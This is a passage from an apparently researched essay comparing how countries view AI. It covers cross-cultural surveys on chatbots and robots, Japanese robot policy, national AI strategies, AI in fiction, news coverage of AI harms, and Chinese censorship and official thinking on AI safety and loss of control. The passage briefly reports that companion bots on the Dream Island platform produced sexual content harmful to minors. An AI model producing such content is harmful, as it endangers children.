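The second study compared 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese participants expected to enjoy a conversation with a chatbot more than one with a stranger, and Americans expected the opposite. How humanlike people considered technology to be (anthropomorphism) partly accounted for the difference between the Americans and each of the East Asian groups. This remained true when the researchers also took into account people's exposure to advanced technology, though they measured exposure with a single question.

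A mediation analysis of a one-off survey cannot establish whether people like chatbots because they see them as human or come to see them as human after enjoying their company. No participant talked to a chatbot, so the studies measured expectations.

Japan fits the thesis less well than China does. The Japanese expected to enjoy a chatbot more than Americans did, but they were no more accepting when they read about someone else who had bonded with one. The Chinese also scored higher than the Japanese on both anthropomorphism and animism. If Shinto were the cause, the Japanese should have scored highest. A simpler explanation for the Chinese enthusiasm is Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of registered users.

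### Controlling AI or connecting with it

Another cultural theory does not involve religion. Some psychologists distinguish between an independent model of the self, in which a person is separate from their surroundings and acts on them, and an interdependent model, in which people and their surroundings influence each other. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, used this distinction to predict what people would want from an ideal AI. They surveyed 116 Chinese, 127 European American and 105 African American participants, but nobody in Japan. Each participant read about one imagined system, such as a home manager or a factory monitor, and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control it and to feel connected with it.

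Chinese respondents rated control about half a point lower than European Americans, and connection 1.2 points higher. The published averages imply that the Chinese respondents gave roughly 3.7 to control and 3.8 to connection, while European Americans gave 4.2 and 2.6. So the Chinese respondents still thought control was important, but they wanted connection just as much.

Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions. Eighty-two per cent of Chinese participants wanted an AI with feelings and emotions, compared with 24 per cent of European Americans and 44 per cent of African Americans. Fifty-two per cent of Chinese participants chose to have the AI set the terms of its interactions with people, compared with 20 per cent of each American group.

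That last answer is the closest any of these experiments comes to the subject of loss of control, and it suggests that the idea alarms Chinese respondents less. But the question was about an ideal AI, which people presumably imagined as a good one, so someone who wanted it to take the lead could still fear an untrustworthy one. The Chinese participants were also nine years younger on average than the European Americans. African Americans fell about halfway between the other two groups on connection, which further complicates any simple contrast between East and West.

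### What the Japanese say about robots

Two studies cast doubt on even the thesis's simplest prediction, that the Japanese like robots more. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) found the Japanese significantly more concerned than others about the effect of robots on society. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), a larger study of 467 people from seven countries, found that Americans had the most positive attitudes. It again concluded that the Japanese were worried, particularly about the emotional side of dealing with robots.

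The paper's figures contradict the stereotype of a Japanese love of robots less strongly than its conclusion does. The Japanese were the third least negative of the seven nationalities about interacting with robots, and also about robots' influence on society. They were the most negative only about robots and emotions, and there they differed significantly only from the Germans. The sample was also unusual, since 81 of the 135 Japanese participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Bartneck's results are therefore good evidence against the stereotype, but poor evidence that the Japanese are especially afraid of robots.

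Other comparisons also disagree with each other. In *Walking in the uncanny valley*, French participants felt warmer towards robots and safer with them than Japanese participants did. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed two decades of research. According to Karpus and colleagues' summary of the review, people in Japan and Korea have more exposure to robots but view them less positively than people in the United States, Australia and France, possibly because they know better what robots can't do.

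In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022) tried to measure attitudes beyond those people state. In two experiments, 320 Dutch and Japanese people answered a questionnaire about robots and took an Implicit Association Test, in which they used two keys to sort pictures of humans and robots along with good and bad words. If people are faster when robots share a key with bad words than with good ones, the test records a preference for humans.

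On the questionnaire, the Japanese were slightly less negative overall than the Dutch, but the difference was borderline in the first experiment and not significant in the second. On the implicit test, both nationalities slightly preferred humans and did not differ significantly. The Japanese preference for humans over robots was weaker than the Dutch preference in the first experiment (0.19 against 0.33 on a scale that runs to 2) and a little stronger in the second (0.29 against 0.25). Psychologists dispute how well such tests predict behaviour, so these results are not conclusive evidence of how the Japanese feel. Still, if a centuries-old tradition had given them a deep affinity with robots, one would expect it to appear in fast, unguarded responses at least as clearly as in a questionnaire.

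The behaviour in the Trust game is the strongest evidence for the thesis, and it shows how people treat a machine, not how much they like it. Little direct evidence supports animism as the cause.

### The official story and its critics

Politics and economics may explain the friendly image of robots in Japan if religion does not. Astro Boy, the android boy who fights evil, has been a national hero since the 1950s. Japanese comics also have evil robots. But according to Bartneck and colleagues, the comics differ from much of Hollywood because they don't put humans on one side and machines on the other in the fight between good and evil.

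Japanese governments have built on this image. Yam and colleagues describe a long official campaign, supported by the mass media, to promote social robots as an answer to a shrinking, ageing population. They argue that such portrayals teach people that accepting robots is the correct attitude. The government's "Society 5.0" strategy promises that robots and AI will care for old people and raise productivity. This is a clear case of a sociotechnical imaginary, because ministries and companies promote this vision of the future. They also have an economic interest in it, since Japanese manufacturers supplied 45 per cent of the world's robots, according to a 2021 industry count that Diana and colleagues cite.

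The Goethe-Institut's *Culture shock in the robot age* warns against concluding that Japanese culture caused these policies. A country short of care workers has a reason to try robots whatever its religion. The review *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* links the spread of care robots in Japan to government support, ageing and pressure on the workforce, and describes the role of culture as unclear.

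Two anthropologists have criticised the official picture. Jennifer Robertson, in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), analysed *Innovation 25*, a 2007 government plan that described the daily life of an imaginary family and its household robot in 2025. She argued that the plan used advanced technology to preserve a conservative social order, in which women run the home and the country needs few immigrants. James Wright observed robots at work in a Japanese care home for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). He found that they tended to create work for the staff, who had to move, supervise and clean them. These criticisms concern women, migrants and care workers, not machines that escape human control.

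Generative AI, which produces text, images and voices, has caused a more public dispute. One of the main sources of complaint has been the anime and manga industry, which had made robots lovable. A 2018 amendment to Japanese copyright law lets developers train AI on protected works without permission in most circumstances. Illustrators objected once image generators could imitate their styles, and in October 2024 a group of well-known voice actors began campaigning against the unauthorised use of their voices. A year later, after users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 had produced clips that resembled famous anime, the government asked the company not to infringe copyright. The minister responsible, Minoru Kiuchi, called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures".

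This fits the tweets about ChatGPT, in which people whose jobs require writing were less positive than others. In Japan, robots are mostly expected to do work that employers can't find people for, whereas generative AI competes with people who already have the work. People's economic position explains why one country can be friendly to robots but divided over generative AI. A national tradition of animism doesn't explain the difference, and neither does censorship, since Japan has a free press and its artists complain openly.

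Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The government justified it on the grounds that Japan was behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens felt uneasy about the technology. That unease is hard to reconcile with the image of a nation comfortable with intelligent machines. The Act nevertheless relies on cooperation and sets no fines. It created a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and lets the government investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and advise the companies involved. Existing laws on crime, privacy and copyright still apply. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a basic plan under the Act that aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Officials thus treat public worry mainly as an obstacle to adoption that safeguards should remove. Japan took a similarly voluntary approach abroad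 in 2023, when it launched the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI with the other G7 countries.

### Sparing a robot and fearing AI

The second player in the Trust game has power over the AI agent, so that player's choice shows how people treat a machine they can exploit. Fear of AI is mostly about machines having power over people. The first player's choice is more relevant to that fear, because a first player who cooperates depends on what the AI does next. In that role, 79 per cent of the Japanese and 78 per cent of the Americans trusted the AI agent. Although the two countries differed widely in their willingness to exploit AI, they were almost equally willing to rely on it. The stakes were at most about two dollars, so this is weak evidence about trust in a medical or military system. But the results don't suggest that Japanese consideration for machines comes with greater confidence in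 them.

Seeing a mind in a machine could even increase fear, since a machine with intentions could have bad ones. Japanese participants in Bartneck's study were relatively relaxed about talking to robots but were the most uneasy about robots with emotions. Anthropomorphism might therefore make people both kinder to AI and more worried about it, and researchers who ask only whether people would enjoy an AI's company would not detect that worry.

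Many AI risks also don't involve robots or relationships with machines. For example, a voice actor who objects to the cloning of her voice is in conflict with the person who cloned it, regardless of how she feels about robot characters like Astro Boy.

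## Government strategies, fiction and news compared

Japan's *Innovation 25* describes an imaginary family with a household robot. AI strategies rarely contain characters, but nearly all describe the society that AI is supposed to bring about, and these descriptions show which dangers officials are willing to discuss. Novels, films and newspapers offer other pictures of that future, and in most countries the government does not write them.

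### Reading a document for its imaginary

The term "sociotechnical imaginary" comes from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim. They defined national imaginaries as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" expressed in a country's scientific and technological projects (quoted in Nerlich 2015). Their original case was nuclear power. In *Containing the Atom* (2009), they argued that the American state presented itself as the regulator that would contain a potentially runaway technology, while South Korea pursued "atoms for development". The two countries then reacted very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

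Jasanoff widened the definition in 2015 to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", so companies and campaign groups, as well as nations, can have an imaginary. But one person's vision doesn't count until other people adopt it and start working towards it, according to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society. An imaginary is less explicit than a frame and less tied to a single issue. For example, a minister may frame job losses as a training problem in one speech, whereas the belief that the nation must grow through technology underlies hundreds of speeches.

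Evidence that citizens share such a belief is rare. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling give one example in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*. After investigators found that the South Korean cloning scientist Hwang Woo-suk had fabricated results, nearly 70 per cent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it really had the technology.

A researcher finds an imaginary in a document by asking what future the writers promise, what they treat as inevitable, which risks they name or leave out, and who acts in that future and who only adapts to it. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) asked similar questions about three AI manifestos, and also asked who would win and lose.

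China's 2017 AI development plan promises an "all-encompassing and ubiquitous intelligent environment" with better living standards. The state is the main actor in the plan, and would use AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" and so keep society stable, which makes citizens the objects of observation. The plan names risks, including lost jobs and violations of privacy, and calls for AI to be safe and controllable, but it contains little about the possibility that the state might misuse what it learns.

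Omissions are the least reliable evidence in a government strategy, because the government may have addressed the missing risk in another document. Official texts also favour the imagination of elites, as *Methodological Pointers*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, warns.

### One story and four national missions

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) is the best-known study of this kind. It is a close reading of 14 documents from the United States, China, France and Germany, mostly from 2017 to 2020, and it found that all four governments told much the same story.

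In this story, AI is a historical force, either a break with everything before it or the next in a series of industrial revolutions. President Emmanuel Macron told a French audience that the revolution was "happening today". Other countries are already racing ahead, so the nation must adopt AI to be prosperous and secure. The German government warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". The outcome is uncertain, with great hopes and serious dangers, so the nation needs leadership, which the government offers to provide.

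Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the story is not quite consistent. If AI's course is inevitable, leaders have little left to decide. The inconsistency is politically useful, though, because it rules out the choice not to build AI while leaving the government in charge of how to build it. In this story, risk is a reason for the state to intervene but not to stop building AI.

The four governments differed over what AI was for:

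| Country | What AI is for | Who or what leads |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Empowering workers and industry, and keeping the national lead | Free enterprise, with government removing barriers |
| China | Raising living standards, and predicting and managing social problems | The party and state |
| France | Human flourishing, especially in health and the environment | The state, as a moral guardian |
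| Germany | Competitive manufacturing, with self-determination for citizens | Industry, within constitutional values |

Macron also warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. The Chinese plan, by contrast, promises large-scale monitoring as a public service.

These contrasts partly reflect the choice of documents. The American set includes two defence strategies and the summary of a White House summit with industry, and most of its texts come from a single administration. The French set includes a presidential speech at the Collège de France, which will contain more philosophy than a Chinese planning document regardless of what the two nations believe.

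The shared story fits the economic explanation fairly well. These four governments have little in common in culture or regime, but each has an AI industry to promote or defend. Political control is a plausible reason for their differing missions, since only the one authoritarian government among them promised closer monitoring. But with only one such country in the sample, the comparison cannot separate the effects of regime and culture.

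Bareis and Katzenbach argue that strategies also help to create the futures they describe. Governments fund the vision, companies and researchers plan around the funding, and abandoning the promise becomes embarrassing, which the paper calls lock-in. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't trace any spending to its results. In 2019, Katzenbach told HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, that it was still hard to evaluate how the strategies' framing affected policy. The review *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) similarly treats strategies as evidence of what institutions want, and requires other evidence of what they do.

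People in a country do not necessarily share their government's vision of AI. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany, and found competing visions within each country.

### Strategies from the rest of the world

A much larger comparison suggests that the ambition is not limited to countries that lead in AI, though claims of inevitability might be. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for strategies from 205 countries and found that 95 had one. They analysed 74 national strategies, along with those of the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region, and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each.

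Of the 74 strategies, 71 included support for national AI research, 68 included ethical use of AI, and 59 aimed to make the country a leader in AI. Kenya's 2025 strategy has the narrower goal of making the country Africa's leading AI hub. Only 23 of the 74 strategies included human rights goals, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. National security appeared in 15, though Faveri and Bhasin note that governments may cover it in separate defence strategies.

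Attention to rights differs within the West as well as between the West and other regions. Within the European Union, member states mentioned human rights as a goal more often than the European Commission did in the common strategy. African national strategies matched their regional strategy most closely of all, with only two national goals missing from the African Union's text. The African Union may have guided its members or collected goals they already had, or both may have borrowed from the same foreign models.

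Governments can also agree on "ethical AI" while disagreeing about the dangers. One may use the phrase with biased lending in mind, and another with foreign companies that take its citizens' data. Faveri and Bhasin coded goals, methods and principles but not feared harms, and they gave a passing mention the same weight as a chapter.

Vijayakumar, in a discussion paper for the Indian research institute RIS, tried to identify the fears that such general language leaves out. She derived four from scholarship on the Global South, and calls them extractivism, exclusion, ethnocentrism and enforcement. She then reviewed AI policies from nine countries, including Argentina, Indonesia, Mauritius and Qatar. The four fears come from academics, so officials in those countries may rank them differently.

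Closer study of a few countries also gives little support to the idea of a common Southern position. *AI Governance at a Cross-Roads in ASEAN and BRICS*, from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, draws on documents and five interviews each in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Singapore. It found no uniform "Third Way", only national priorities that depended on population, local technology industries and development goals. Groupings based on computer analysis of the strategies' wording also cross regional lines. In a 2026 paper by Singh, Dua and Shehu, summarised by George Mason University, Spain belongs to both a European and a Latin American cluster.

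Faveri and Bhasin's comparison, the largest of these, is limited to strategies available in English. This presumably excluded a larger share of the strategies from Latin America and French-speaking Africa than from northern Europe. Governments may also have written the English versions partly for investors and diplomats, a likely audience for promises of leadership and ethics.

### Intelligent machines in fiction

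Stories can influence how a society imagines a technology when people start to use them in arguments. Opponents of genetically modified crops coined "Frankenfoods" from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. According to the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, the *Godzilla* films helped to define how people imagined nuclear catastrophe after the Second World War.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works from the English-speaking West for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live longer but fear losing their humanity, and hope to escape work but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will then have no need of one another. They hope for power over their enemies but fear that the machines will rebel. The four fears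 cover unemployment and loss of control, but not discrimination or dependence on foreign firms, which come up often in diplomacy.

Cave and Dihal then studied other cultures through the Global AI Narratives project and a book of essays, *Imagining AI* (2023). The book starts from the view that Hollywood dominates how people picture AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, and aims to recover other traditions, some of them very old. In a tale from the *Liezi*, a classic Daoist text, a craftsman presents King Mu of Zhou with an artificial performer that sings, dances and then winks at the royal concubines. The furious king is about to execute the craftsman, who takes the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood and glue, and the king is delighted. The danger in this story comes from the king's temper rather than from the machine.

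The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, one of the subjects of *Imagining AI*, came closer to the modern idea of losing control of AI. In *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a supercomputer to plan its wars. The machine has no wish to harm its makers, but it loses interest in strategy, lectures scientists on the shortcomings of the human mind, and eventually falls silent. Lem lived under communist censorship, which may be one reason the disobedient computer is American.

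The Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), a huge commercial success in India, shows Hollywood's influence but sets its robot uprising in a plot about jealousy and misuse. Its animatronics came from Legacy Effects, an American studio founded by veterans of the workshop that had built the Terminator, and it ends with an army of killer androids. The android hero falls in love with his inventor's fiancée, and he turns murderous only after a rival scientist rebuilds him with a destructive chip.

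These works can't safely be taken as evidence of national attitudes, though writers have treated Astro Boy that way for Japan. Literary scholars pick stories because they are interesting, and an unusual story may have had few readers. Hollywood's influence is also easier to see in film-making than in people's beliefs. *Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal, offers some direct evidence about the British public. They asked a representative sample of 1,078 people about the four hopes and four fears. Only two of the eight, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern, and a quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey shows that these stories match existing feelings, but it can't show that the stories produced them.

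### News about AI risk in six countries

Newspaper articles are closer to everyday argument than government strategies or novels, and there are enough of them to analyze quantitatively. Allaham and colleagues began by searching GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for 40 AI-related terms. They limited the search to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

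After removing press releases and news aggregators, the researchers downloaded the 31,252 articles they could retrieve. The language model GPT-4o picked out those describing effects of AI, summarised every negative effect, and assigned each one to a domain of the MIT AI Risk Repository. It identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. On a sample of 300 harms that the researchers had labelled themselves, the model scored 0.90 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect.

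The figures below are percentages of each country's articles. One article can count in several columns.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
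| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |

The researchers used a chi-square test, which compares the actual number of articles with the number expected if country made no difference. For malicious use, the result was 46.9 with five degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of countries). Chance alone would produce a value above 20.5 less than once in a thousand. The difference is therefore real within this sample, but not large. Cramér's V, a standard measure of association from 0 to 1, is about 0.06 (√(46.9 ÷ 12,385)). The test also treats articles as independent, although many outlets may cover the same scandal in the same week.

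American outlets gave malicious use the smallest share, and Indian outlets were lowest on discrimination and toxicity. Indian articles touched on fewer of the four kinds of harm in general (their percentages add up to 95, compared with 120 for South Africa), so the low figure needn't mean that Indian editors care little about discrimination. Shorter articles could produce this pattern.

Allaham's team suggests that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why discrimination came up most in South Africa and Israel, which is reasonable, but the study didn't test it. The economic explanation only partly fits. South African outlets wrote most about socioeconomic harm, as one might expect in a very unequal country, but outlets in India, which is poorer, wrote less about it than American or British ones.

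Politics within one country made at least as much difference as nationality. In the United States, discrimination and toxicity came up in 36.1 per cent of articles in right-leaning outlets and 24.9 per cent in left-leaning ones, a wider gap than the one between Israel and India. Their concerns also differed, with right-leaning outlets complaining that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and left-leaning outlets reporting on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against people of colour.

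The category for AI safety and failures has the same problem. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and losing control of civilisation. The American figure of 20.0 per cent for this category therefore does not measure how much Americans read about loss of control.

News coverage does not show what people believe. American outlets devoted the smallest share of their articles to malicious use, but half of Americans in Pew's survey were mainly concerned about AI. The share measures the mix of topics, not the amount of worry. Readers may also skip an article, distrust it or take something else from it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) dealt with part of this problem by combining millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews. It draws on a distinction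 in sociology between framing, which is public, and interpretation, which is private. But the interviews were with AI professionals, who may interpret coverage differently from other readers. Newspapers are an even poorer guide to opinion in China, where the party and state own the leading ones.

The study includes only English-language articles, so it leaves out the Hindi press in India, Hebrew newspapers in Israel, and isiZulu and Afrikaans newspapers in South Africa, but little of the British or Australian press. India's English-language papers have a disproportionately urban and educated readership. If a Hindi or Tamil daily had reported often on AI and caste, or on voice-cloning scams in small towns, its coverage would not have changed India's figures. The study also omits articles behind paywalls.

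## China: state media, censorship and online discussion

In China, the articles that officials promote and those that censors delete both mainly show what the government wants. Evidence of what ordinary people think has to come from a few surveys, some court cases and discussion of topics that officials leave alone.

### The official story

The Chinese government says AI will make the nation stronger and its people better off. Its 2017 development plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Yaqiu Wang explains that once Beijing calls a technology strategic, local governments, banks, companies and research institutes all work toward the same goal, because subsidies, loans and state contracts follow the policy.

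In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, added targets for AI use. Its "AI Plus" initiative aims for new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Generative AI adoption, the nearest available comparison, was 42.8 per cent in December 2025, according to official figures in Blockport's *Hangzhou Court*. An editor who dwells on reasons not to use AI is therefore working against a national goal.

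State media closely repeat the leadership's language. Five days after President Xi Jinping spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, a Chinese-language feature by Xinhua (2026) used his description of AI as the "new engine" of world economic growth as a heading and repeated his comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. In March of that year, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, co-organised a media forum on using AI to produce "positive energy", the party's term for uplifting content. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) describes how participants discussed making official messages more human and more likely to go viral. A commentary on the forum in the online edition of the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, expressed none of the worry about errors and public trust that is common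 among journalists elsewhere.

State media doesn't always persuade people. In January 2026 it remade "New Boy", a 1999 pop song that celebrated Windows 98 and the new millennium, as "New Bot". According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the remake didn't become a hit, and listeners kept lamenting in comments on the original that such an optimistic time would never return.

Complaints can also change the official line. When drivers worried about losing work to robotaxis, Xinhua compared opponents of automation to a sock knitter who smashes a knitting machine. State outlets later treated the same worry as a legitimate problem for the government to solve, according to *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Coverage of AI companions changed in a similar way. State media at first described a "golden period" for the industry, but turned to child protection after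 bots on the platform Dream Island produced sexual content harmful to minors. In 2026 regulators limited how minors may use such services.

### What censors remove and what they allow

In China, both officials and private platforms censor posts, now with the help of AI, according to *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026). They rarely give reasons, so individual cases are hard to interpret. Lao Dongyan, the law professor who criticised face recognition in the Beijing subway, had more than 400,000 followers on the microblogging platform Weibo when her entire account went blank in 2022, a month before a party congress. *Another China policy critic vanishes* (Chen) reported that the reason was unclear. Lao had also criticised abuses of Covid-19 controls, so AI may have had nothing to do with it. Her later suspension is better evidence, because it followed her criticism of a specific proposal,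 the national online identity system.

Censorship of writing about AI extends beyond criticism of surveillance. Among the removed articles that Yaqiu Wang lists, some urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", and others warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. People have also tried to criticise surveillance without words. At a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023, police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera, and the next year the city confined the festivities to designated venues.

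The limits on public discussion can change, as they did for self-driving accidents. In April 2024 an Aito M7 using an assisted-driving system hit a road maintenance vehicle in Shanxi province and burned. A woman who said the crash had killed her husband, brother and son posted videos asking for an investigation. Her posts soon disappeared, as did a business outlet's long article questioning the safety of such systems, according to The Star's *How safe are driverless cars in China?* (2024). National state media ignored the crash for nine days and then posted the carmaker's statement denying responsibility.

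In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier in Anhui province, killing three university students. The company said the driver had taken over from the assisted-driving system one second before the crash. The news spread widely. One woman publicly asked why the car had caught fire and wrote "We just want an explanation", according to an AFP report on Seed Daily. The industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms like "autonomous driving" for systems that only assist the driver, according to Caixin's *State Reins In Autonomous Driving Hype After Deadly Crash* (2025). In July state television showed tests of 36 car models, and slightly fewer than half could safely avoid a crash near a construction site at night. By December regulators had approved only two of nine companies' plans for more automated cars, and only as taxis on a few stretches of highway, The Star's *China delays plans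 for mass production of self-driving cars after accident* (2025) reported.

Censors may have allowed the discussion because ministries had already decided to act, or the ministries may have acted because the news had spread too far to suppress. The Star reported that public discussion prompted the Ministry of Public Security to get involved, which supports the second explanation. Coverage was open again in December 2025, when a robotaxi in Hunan province trapped a person underneath it. Video circulated online, and Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) appeared within three days.

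Officials can respond to complaints about a carmaker by regulating it and take credit for doing so, but complaints about face recognition in the subway are about the officials themselves. This difference would also explain why people can talk about job losses and scams.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays about advanced AI. One essay was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Another was "The Adolescence of Technology" by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. Eighty-five per cent of the sources summarised the essays without taking a position, and many faithfully conveyed their warnings of catastrophic risk. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, one user compared humanity to passengers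 discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

But only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks editors mostly made such cuts on their own initiative, partly because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. The study covers media for people who already follow AI, and a neutral summary doesn't mean its readers were convinced. Still, the study shows that Chinese media can discuss human extinction more freely than the dangers of the party's power.

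### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A document about AI *anquan* may therefore concern a model that its makers can't control, an attack by hackers, or a chatbot's answer to a politically sensitive question, as Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains. The bilingual text of Xi's Shanghai speech, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, shows how much depends on the translator:

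| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障 | How to guarantee *anquan* | "How to ensure security" |
| 确保安全可控 | Ensure *anquan* and controllability | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" |
| 发展和安全并重 | Equal weight for development and *anquan* | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | *Anquan*, reliable, controllable | "safe, secure and controllable" |

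In Chinese, Xi gave development and *anquan* equal weight. An English reader sees a strong emphasis on safety and no mention of a balance.

China's safety rules for chatbots put political risks first. Standards that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025 require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions every month. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. One set of sample questions treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) therefore warns against the view, held by Sheehan among others, that Chinese and international ideas of AI safety are converging.

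Sheehan's best counterexample is a party document of July 2024 that called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The document listed this system alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and dealt with the content that generative AI produces in a separate section, so the word can hardly mean censorship there. The disagreement is partly about which documents to read, and the government seems to use the word in both senses.

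"Controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is just as ambiguous. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. An official who worries about foreign suppliers would consider a Chinese-made chip controllable even if the model running on it behaves unpredictably.

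### From scientists' warnings to Xi's speech

The term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), comes closer to what Western researchers worry about. Leading Chinese scientists took up the idea several years before Xi applied the term to AI. In 2021 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper about systems that might improve themselves until they far surpass humans. He and his co-authors argued that, without sufficient countermeasures, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". In 2023 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who had won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, joined Yoshua Bengio and others in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction.

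These scientists disagree about how urgent the danger is. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued for shifting research towards safety immediately. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also counts Huang Tiejun, who heads a similar laboratory in Beijing, among the most vocal scientists on the subject. None of them is a dissident, and people who warn of catastrophe can reach officials through accepted channels because, according to Sheehan, professors advise the Chinese government more than company executives do.

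Official language moved in the same direction:

- September 2021: an expert committee of the science ministry included keeping AI "always under human control" in a list of ethical norms.
- October 2023: Xi endorsed the same principle. Weeks later, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain, though Sheehan notes that it also wanted to avoid exclusion from international rule-making.
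- February 2025: China launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank.
- Spring 2025: the leadership spoke for the first time of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, as the newsletter AI Safety in China noted.
- September 2025: a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework discussed loss of control and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, as another analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes.

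In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. Arcesati calls this his first known mention of the risk specifically for AI, though he had raised it in January for future technologies. She thinks he probably meant AI systems that misbehave, because he distinguished between "inherent and secondary" risks, and inherent risks could include flaws in a model's design. But she doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match human intentions. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theoretical journal had used a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power.

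Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a real change in emphasis and attributes it to China's economic and technical position. When Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote. Now that the models are close to the best, China also has to reassure foreign customers and governments. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expects stricter rules and more testing before release, but notes that Xi still supports open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

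The speech alone doesn't show how worried Xi is. He mentions loss of control only in one short phrase near the end, and in the passage on risk he also attacks countries that stretch the idea of national security, presumably a reference to American restrictions on technology. Arcesati suggests watching whether the government speeds up technical safety research or mainly tightens its control over the industry.

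### Careers, layoffs and the courts

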